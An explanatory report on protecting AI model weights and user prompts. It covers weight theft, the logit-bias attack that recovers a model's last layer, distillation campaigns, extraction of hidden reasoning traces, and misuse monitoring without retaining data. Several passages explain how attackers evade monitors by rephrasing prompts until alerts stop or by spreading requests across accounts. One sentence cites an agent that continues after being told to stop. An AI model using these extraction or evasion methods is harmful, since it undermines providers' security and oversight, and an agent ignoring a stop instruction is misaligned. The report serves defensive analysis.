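Slowing a theft has some value even if nobody notices it. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was 93 days behind the leading closed ones. Copying a terabyte at 1 Mbit/s takes about as long, so a competitor who stole a newly released model at that speed might finish about when it could download a comparable one for free. Other estimates of the gap are longer, though, and a model the company hasn't released yet would keep its value for longer.

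Network limits don't stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Copying a terabyte to a pocket-sized disk takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. RAND's measures therefore include guards, searches for unauthorised devices and, at the higher levels, a ban on bringing devices near the machines. Network limits also don't apply to the fast channel that delivers weights to new servers. An attacker who can register a machine as a new server may receive the whole model, so the provider should release the key only after attestation.

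### Leaks from trusted recipients

Two well-known leaks happened without an attack on the developer's servers. In February 2023, Meta announced a family of models called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the internet forum 4chan as a public download. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people had already made.

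In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and it performed unusually well. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version. That version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to its recipient.

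RAND cites these two cases as one definite and one arguable irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Mistral had distributed its model fairly openly, so it lost less than a company with a closely guarded model would have. In both cases the recipients had legitimate access, so limits on data leaving the developer's own network would not have prevented either leak. A watermark can't undo a leak, but it may reveal who broke the agreement, which could deter an employee of a known customer.

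### A sealed copy in the customer's data centre

Some customers won't send their prompts to any outside company. A provider can offer them a sealed deployment, in which the model runs on their premises but their staff can't read the weights.

Some providers already offer such deployments. Google made its Gemini models available for customers' own data centres in August 2025, including sites without an internet connection. Cohere and Mistral also install models on customers' machines. Other providers could follow the NVIDIA and Red Hat designs for delivering encrypted models. A provider may also make a special arrangement for a particularly sensitive customer, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it installed one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

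The customer gains much more privacy, because prompts don't pass through a router or a host, and the provider can't retain them, train on them or hand them to a court if it never receives them. The customer can enforce this with a firewall instead of trusting a contract. The firewall should block all outgoing connections by default, and the customer should examine any that the provider says it needs, because error reports and usage statistics can contain parts of prompts. However, the customer has to buy or rent the hardware, and new versions may arrive late, especially at a site with no internet connection.

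Weights are much harder for the provider to protect on a customer's premises than in its own data centre. The customer controls the building, the network and the guards, so the provider can't enforce limits on outgoing data or prevent someone from removing a disk. The provider has to rely mainly on encryption, but the customer's technicians have all the access that a DDRop attack requires. They can also take a machine offline and repeat the attack for months without the provider noticing.

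The risk grows with each customer. If every site has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of 50 sites does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The 1% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a provider might accept one customer like Los Alamos and refuse 50 ordinary companies. The model is also only as secure as its weakest site. If a provider spends heavily to reach level 4 and then installs a copy in a level 2 data centre, a crime syndicate has a reasonable chance of stealing it.

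The provider can reduce the risk by requiring an approved site with guards and cameras, sealing the machines so that opening them leaves traces, and giving each customer a differently watermarked copy. If the site has a connection, the provider can also issue keys that expire after a day and renew them only after a fresh attestation. The provider can then shut down a machine it no longer trusts, but this doesn't help once someone has copied the decrypted weights. At a site with no connection, keys have to last longer, and the provider may learn of a theft only when the model appears elsewhere.

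The provider can also limit its losses from theft by installing an older model, which competitors and open-weight developers may already have caught up with. Many customers who want to summarise confidential files or search internal documents don't need the newest model. Those who do may have to wait until the provider judges that a leak would no longer do much damage.

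## What a model's answers reveal about its weights and abilities

The answers a provider sends to customers can reveal information about a model even if its weights file is secure. Researchers have used ordinary API access to calculate part of a model's weights and infer details of its architecture. Competitors can also train a rival model on the answers, giving it similar abilities without access to the original weights. Providers have made the weights much harder to calculate, but answers good enough for customers can still be used to train other models.

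### Calculating the last layer

In its last step before choosing a token, a model multiplies the final hidden state v by a matrix of weights W:

logits = W · v

The model's last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so a list of 100,000 logits may contain only a few thousand independent numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

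Take a model with five tokens and h = 2. The attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, v = (3, 1) | Prompt 2, v = (1, 2) | Prompt 3, v = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| D | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| E | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The logits for prompt 3 are the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2, so they add no new information. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two lists, so the table of logits has rank 2 however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker can find h by collecting lists until new ones add no information.

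Real logits contain rounding errors that keep a new list from ever exactly matching a mixture of earlier ones, so Carlini and colleagues calculated how much each independent direction contributes to the data and looked for a sudden drop. On an open model with h = 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions.

The lists also contain the weights in a scrambled form. The attacker can use the columns for prompts 1 and 2 as a substitute for W, in which token A has the row (3, 1) instead of (1, 0). With this substitute, the hidden state (1, 0) produces the same logits for prompt 1 as the real W does with (3, 1). In general, for any invertible h × h matrix G,

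W · v = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · v)

The attacker recovers the layer's weight matrix W only up to an unknown linear transformation G, because the logits are the same for every G. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for a standard transformer, logits alone can't determine W exactly.

### What the attack cost

The team knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Developers use this feature to block a word or favour certain answers.

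The bias let the team recover the other logits too. Suppose D has a logit of 7 and E has a logit of 2, which is too low to appear in the API's reply. If the attacker adds 100 to E, the reply shows E 95 above D. Subtracting 100 gives the true difference, −5. By repeating this with other tokens, the attacker can reconstruct the whole list, except for a constant added to every logit, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

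| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five values of h were correct. The researchers recovered the full layer for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. They protected the weights of the other three models by not running the full attack on them.

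The last layer is a tiny part of a large model. With Kimi K3's vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and hidden states of 7,168 numbers, it would contain about 1.15 billion weights, or 0.04% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the model applies nonlinear functions between them. They also found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The attack mattered because nobody had previously extracted precise weights from a commercial language model this way.

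### A signature for each model

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same weakness at about the same time and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated h for a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The drop in their data came at 4,600 to 4,650, but they guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data can only make h look larger. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed either figure.

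Finlayson and colleagues also showed that the logits can identify a model. In the five-token example, C's logit always equals A's plus B's, and E's always equals A's minus B's. A list of logits that breaks these rules must come from a different model. The rules are so sensitive to the weights that an output from one saved version of a small open model didn't fit the rules for the versions saved just before and after it.

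Customers could use this signature to check what a provider is running. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the rules stay the same, the provider may have changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the rules change too, it has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. The signature could also reveal that a company is selling someone else's open-weight model as its own, or that a rival is running stolen weights, though either could avoid detection by training the model a little further.

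The same rules reduce the number of API requests needed to collect a full list of logits. In the example, anyone who knows the rules needs only A and B to calculate the other three. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, the number of requests falls from 20,000 to 800.

### What logits still reveal

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. One fix the researchers suggested is to forbid requests that both set a logit bias and ask for log-probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can adjust the bias until the model chooses a different token. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that mapping a model like gpt-3.5-turbo costs about $16,000 without log-probabilities and about $500 with them.

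Removing the bias feature altogether would have stopped every method the researchers knew of in 2024, but honest developers would lose a convenient way to control the output. A provider could keep some of this benefit by offering a list of forbidden words instead. It could also add noise to the logits, which would make them somewhat less accurate for everyone who uses them.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) tests whether logits reveal attributes of the input that the user's question wasn't about. With only the 20 highest logits, a classifier trained on as few as 100 examples could predict some of these attributes better than chance. The leaked information is about the input rather than the weights, but it matters to anyone who shares logits while keeping the input private. The result also suggests that commercial APIs still return enough logits to leak some information.

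No published attack appears to have recovered the weights of a large commercial model's inner layers from its answers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists isolated components that researchers had stolen by then, such as the last layer and the method for choosing tokens, but its own analysis is theoretical and covers simpler models.

However, some of the homomorphic encryption designs described earlier could make the old attack possible again, because they send all the logits to the user's device. The user would then have complete lists without needing the bias trick. For Llama-3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a little over 4,096 output tokens should be enough to recover the last layer, if the small errors from encryption don't interfere. A provider with a secret model should therefore choose the token on the server, even though this is slower.

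### How distillation copies abilities

A competitor usually wants a model that works as well as the original, and it doesn't need the original's weights to build one. It can use distillation, which means training a new model, called the student, on the original's answers.

Suppose the original model, called the teacher, answers a question with "Canberra". The student initially gives that token a probability of 20%. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

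−ln(0.20) ≈ 1.61

Training adjusts the student's weights to make "Canberra" more likely. At a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22. The developer repeats this over millions or billions of tokens. If the teacher's logits are available, the student can also learn the probabilities the teacher assigned to other answers, such as "Sydney", so it learns more from each token.

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers ends up with different weights, and it may also have a different number of layers and a different vocabulary. It learns only what the collected answers demonstrate. A student trained on programming answers may write code like its teacher but still be poor at law, whereas someone who steals the teacher's weights gets all of its abilities.

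Developers often distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which are cheaper versions of larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which many people regard as legitimate. The current dispute is about companies that distil a provider's models secretly, on a large scale and against the provider's terms, to build competing products.

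### The campaigns that American companies report

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described such campaigns in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google Cloud reported more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google wrote that such attempts came from researchers and companies around the world.

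Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail, accusing three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that in June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of using nearly 25,000 more fake accounts between April and June.

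| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents |

The companies used Claude for more than example answers. DeepSeek also had it grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favour those that score well. Developers can also use a strong model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks for the model they are training.

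Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of accounts. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. The evidence is fairly specific, but it is in private logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

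### The government's advisory

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to the advisory, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

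The published numbers don't show how much the companies depended on distillation. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of those Anthropic reported in February. If distillation was the core of DeepSeek's work, the company must have taken much more from other models or through accounts that Anthropic didn't find.

Some of the advisory's dates also don't fit. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it can't have used them to train the original R1. The agencies also write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so Moonshot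 could have used this data only in the last weeks of training.

These problems are a reason to treat the advisory's details with caution, but they don't clear the companies. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China's government responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. That warning doesn't answer the specific accusations. Anthropic's February post doesn't include a response from any of the three companies it names.

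The United States has few ways to punish unauthorised distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls don't cover it when it is done at scale. The White House promised action in April, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that its plan would frighten Chinese AI companies.

Anthropic also presents distillation as a safety problem, because a student is unlikely to keep its teacher's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Like a stolen copy of the weights, a student lacks the filters in the provider's gateway. Whether it learns to refuse dangerous requests depends on whether its developer includes refusals in the training data.

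### Extracting hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces are valuable to a distiller because they show the student model how to solve a problem as well as its solution. Google normally gives users only a summary of the traces, and OpenAI also withholds the raw traces.

O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks to test what hiding exact reasoning traces protects. Students that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries.

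Attackers have therefore tried to get the hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models to reproduce the traces, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

In October, the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the flaw let Xint extract raw reasoning traces from OpenAI's most advanced models. The researchers could also move traces from one model to another, which might make distillation cheaper, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026). The flaw exposed reasoning and not weights,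 but it shows that the provider has to protect the traces in every feature that handles the conversation, not only leave them out of the final answer.

OpenAI has since described stronger protection in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Its software scans the commands that a model sends to outside tools for hidden reasoning. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

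That is a large improvement, though at a rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would still produce about 2,000 traces. The tests also can't measure resistance to tricks that OpenAI hasn't thought of. A distiller can also ask for a substitute for the traces. DeepSeek, for example, prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the model's actual reasoning, but it can still be good training material.

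Hiding the traces hurts honest customers. O'Shei argues that they pay for these tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, because the reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If customers see only a summary, the agent may do more damage before anyone stops it. OpenAI's experiment supports hiding the exact traces from distillers, but it doesn't measure the harm to honest customers.

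### Limits and identity checks

Withholding logits protects the last layer but does little against distillation, since the student can learn from text alone. Limits on the number of requests have a similar weakness. If the Alibaba campaign was spread evenly over its accounts and over three months, each account made

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 91) ≈ 13 requests per day

Many ordinary users send more than that, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would make the service useless for them. Limits work better against a campaign with few accounts. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or thousands per account. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, though some enthusiastic new customers would also fit that description.

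Limits can also slow the theft of the last layer, which takes far more requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model with h = 4,096, an attacker needs 25,000 requests for each full list of logits, or about 102 million in total. At 1,000 requests per minute, that would take 71 days. An attacker could split the requests among many accounts, so the provider would have to count requests across all of them. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling users' queries in this way creates its own privacy risk.

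Identity checks make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic has tightened them for its student, security research and start-up programmes, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Genuine applicants have to provide more proof and may wait longer for access. Strict checks also rule out the anonymous payment systems that some users rely on for privacy.

There is little evidence that these checks work. Anthropic announced the stricter rules in February, and the Alibaba campaign, which it calls the largest yet, began in April. Better detection may explain part of the higher count, but the checks didn't prevent a very large campaign. They also can't stop a company from buying conversations that other people have had with a model, because the buyer doesn't need an account. Martindale describes this method as hard to block.

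### Detecting coordinated accounts

Single requests often look harmless, so providers search for patterns across accounts. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. Another sign is tens of thousands of small variations on one prompt, all targeting the same skill.

The MiniMax case is the best evidence for this approach. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Detection gave Anthropic a detailed view of the operation, but MiniMax had still completed more than 13 million exchanges. Google had a better result against a smaller campaign. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the company says it recognised the prompts in real time and protected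 the reasoning traces. Neither company says how many campaigns it missed or how many customers it wrongly suspected.

False alarms are likely because legitimate businesses also send repetitive prompts. An insurer that uses one template to summarise 50,000 claims could look much like a distiller. If the provider closes its account, the insurer at least knows about it and can appeal.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the data is less useful for training. An insurer mistaken for a distiller might get worse summaries without ever finding out. Actual distillers may be more likely to notice, since NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Anthropic is developing safeguards meant to make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers,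 but it hasn't published results.

Providers can also share information with each other, which helps when a campaign spreads its requests over several companies and cloud platforms. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities. As a result, information about customers' accounts may reach more organisations. Sharing payment and network data reveals less than sharing prompts, but a provider must read prompts to search for repeated ones, which it can't do if a privacy technology hides them.

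## Detecting misuse when the provider cannot read the prompts

Providers inspect prompts partly to catch people who use their models for cyberattacks, weapons work or distillation campaigns. Every method that hides prompts from the provider removes some of the evidence of such misuse. How much it removes depends on whether a single request is enough to reveal the misuse or software has to compare many requests.

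### Checking one request

A provider can check a single request without storing it. A classifier, usually a small model, reads the prompt and the answer and estimates how likely they are to involve something forbidden, such as malware. If the estimate is too high, the server refuses to answer, and it can delete the text either way.

Protected hardware allows the same check. The classifier runs inside the protected virtual machine, next to the main model, and attestation can cover its code too. Homomorphic encryption is less suitable. The server could run the classifier on the encrypted prompt, but only the user could decrypt the result, and someone misusing the model could misreport it.

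| How the customer protects the prompt | Checks on one request | Checks across requests |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR on ordinary servers | Work normally | Limited to what the provider may still keep |
| Redaction | Usually work, because most of the request stays readable | Work if the provider keeps the redacted text |
| Anonymous payment and a relay | Work normally | Fail if nothing links the requests |
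| Protected hardware | Work inside the protected machine | Need storage that outlasts the request |
| Homomorphic encryption | Only the user can read the result | Limited to account details and traffic |

### Why some checks need a memory

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives an example of misuse that checking each conversation separately would miss. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from an honest researcher, but someone who asks both may be preparing an attack.

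A simple calculation shows how much the combination can add. Suppose there is one attacker for every 10,000 honest customers, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest customer to send a certain kind of question. After n such questions from one account, the odds that it belongs to an attacker are

odds = (1 / 10,000) × 3ⁿ

One question gives a probability of 0.03%, and ten give about 86%. A system that does not retain requests never gets above 0.03%. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is too optimistic. A company that tests its clients' security sends dozens of these questions for legitimate reasons, so a real system would need more evidence before raising an alarm.

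The system could do this calculation without keeping any text, because it only needs a running score for each account. But a score covers only the patterns its designers anticipated. If they discover a new kind of attack, they can't search old scores for it, and nobody can tell from a score whether an alarm was false. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that any system that detects behaviour over time has to retain something, and that providers disagree about how much of the original text they need besides the signals.

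### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved API customers can have zero data retention instead, but the safety checks on their traffic used to look at each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an extension called Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI began rolling it out on 22 September. According to Faisal, the company introduced Private Intelligence, a package combining PSP with its Private Inference service, at its developer conference a week later.

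The consultancy Convective describes the storage steps in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, based on OpenAI's implementation guide. Together with OpenAI's own account, they give this sequence:

1. A classifier refers an interaction for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it earlier.
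3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is, but no copy. If the customer has added its own key, OpenAI can't decrypt the record with its key alone.
4. Automated systems analyse related interactions together. OpenAI says that they discard the data afterwards and retain only narrow signals about any abuse.
5. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI sees only its category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to take action against the account.
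6. The customer investigates with its own records. It can share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

Because of the second step, "zero retention" can leave up to 30 days of encrypted prompts in the customer's own storage. The customer has to secure them, and a court could presumably demand them from the customer instead of OpenAI.

OpenAI's promise also covers only its employees, not its software. The analysis program has to read the text somewhere, so the customer needs to know where the program runs and what else it could do. PSP doesn't hide the prompt from the server that runs the model either. Private Inference is meant to do that.

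The first step may leave a gap in detection. If every request in an attack looks innocent, the classifier may refer none of them, and the system then depends on sampling. Suppose an attack consists of 20 such requests and the system needs at least two of them to notice a pattern. If it samples a share s of all requests, the chance of storing at least two is

1 − (1 − s)²⁰ − 20s(1 − s)¹⁹

This is 1.7% for a sampling rate of 1% and 61% for a rate of 10%, though both sampling rates are only illustrations. OpenAI could also have the classifier refer mildly suspicious requests, but the customer would then have to store more requests.

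### When OpenAI can suspend zero retention

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, even under zero data retention (ZDR). US law requires providers to report apparent cases.

OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, if it notifies them in writing beforehand. It then has two alternatives:

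- **Private Retention with PSP.** OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Employees don't review it unless the law requires them to.
- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag, and employees may read it.

A customer that wants an irrevocable guarantee, as Palantir does from Anthropic, therefore doesn't get one from OpenAI's standard terms.

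### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic started from the opposite position, with its 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. In September 2026, after customers objected, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to make it broadly available that autumn.

A company that uses EFS can keep the activity data in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the prompts.

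Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys, and fully automated review. If a company moves its logs to its own storage but doesn't turn on automated review, Anthropic employees may still read its flagged conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and transferring the data.

The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies to the data. If they can delete it after a day, for example, Anthropic's software can't connect requests sent a week apart. OpenAI's 30-day minimum avoids this problem but gives the customer less control.

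| | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Activity data for monitoring |
| Where it stores them | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's cloud storage, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can add a key that OpenAI lacks | The customer, if it chooses this |
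| What reaches the provider's staff | The alert's category and severity | No prompts, if the customer chooses automated review |
| Who acts on an alert | The customer investigates, and OpenAI can act against the account | The customer |

Neither system helps people with personal accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that ZDR never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its most capable models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

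### If the customer is the attacker

Both systems work best when the customer also wants to catch the attacker. If a thief uses a bank's stolen API key, or an employee misuses the bank's account, the bank has a strong reason to act on the alert. Its staff can also judge the alert better than the provider could, because they know how the account is normally used.

Under EFS, a dishonest customer could defeat the cross-request checks by ignoring the alert, because Anthropic relies on the customer to investigate. Anthropic hasn't explained in its announcement whether it also learns of the alert, or what it does if a customer never responds. Safeguards that refuse individual requests would still work.

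PSP is stronger in this respect because OpenAI gets the category and severity whatever the customer does, and can act on them. But OpenAI has less evidence to consider when the customer appeals. A customer could hand over a few harmless conversations and withhold the incriminating ones. OpenAI's index would help it notice this, since the index lists the records that should exist. OpenAI could also use the index to tell that a customer had deleted records early, though not what was in them.

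In both systems, an attacker may learn from the alerts how to avoid detection. The attacker can rephrase a request until the alerts stop, then use that wording from another account. Providers could delay alerts or make them less specific, but honest customers would then find them harder to investigate.

Attackers who spread their work over several companies' accounts are harder to detect, because their prompts would be in different customers' storage, under different keys. The provider could compare the alerts from each account, but it would need every customer's permission to analyse all the text together. An app with many users poses a similar difficulty, since the provider may see them all as one account. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

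### The argument over scanning

Privacy advocates worry that a provider or government could expand what the system scans for once it exists. The classifier scans everything it receives, so it could detect leaked documents or political views as easily as malware. A customer who sees only that alerts are rare can't tell what else the software detects.

Security researchers and privacy groups raised a similar concern in 2021, when Apple announced a plan to compare photos on users' iPhones with a database of known child abuse images before uploading them. They objected that governments could force Apple to add other images to the database. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

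OpenAI can impose its Safety Retention terms only because of severe risks. Under those terms, however, it may store and read anything its classifiers flag as a possible violation of its usage policies or the customer's agreement, which cover much more than severe risks.

Attestation could limit this kind of expansion by letting customers check that the provider hasn't changed the classifier. The provider would have to publish the classifier or let an independent auditor inspect it. Publication would also help attackers, who could test their prompts on a copy. Providers need to update classifiers quickly when new attacks appear, so auditors would have to keep up. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists software updates,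 appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges.

Providers reply that more capable models can do more damage. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Monitoring can also detect a model misbehaving when the user has no bad intent. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop. Customers have as much interest as providers in detecting this.

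The argument for monitoring is strongest for the most capable models. An attacker can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model, and the best of those are only a few months behind the most capable models. Monitoring an older model therefore does little to stop a determined attacker, yet its honest users lose as much privacy as users of the most capable models.

Customers have their own legal duties. A law firm must protect privileged documents, and a drug company may restrict who can read its safety reports. Such customers told Anthropic that they accept monitoring but want their own staff, who already have clearance, to do the reviewing. They also objected to Anthropic storing the data, because they would have to notify their clients of a new data vendor and update their contracts. EFS and PSP address both complaints, but the customer has to do more of the work. Gogia says that ZDR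 also shifts the burden of investigation to the customer.

### How much misuse only appears across accounts

Neither company has published figures on how much misuse it can find only by comparing requests or accounts. Anthropic writes that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, which is plausible but doesn't show how common such misuse is. The argument for keeping everyone's prompts is much weaker if checks on single requests catch 95% of serious cases than if they catch half.

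The distillation campaigns are the best public evidence that comparing accounts is useful. In the campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the average account sent too few requests to stand out. Payment details, internet addresses and timing helped Anthropic link such accounts, and a provider can keep those records even if it deletes every prompt. The campaigns therefore don't prove that a provider needs to store the prompts.

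Providers could use data they already have to measure how much storing prompts helps them detect misuse. Anthropic, for example, could take the cases of misuse it has confirmed from its 30-day logs and run two tests on each, one using only the single-request classifier and the other adding account and payment data but no stored text. It needed the stored prompts to detect any cases that both tests miss. This comparison would leave out any misuse that Anthropic never discovered.
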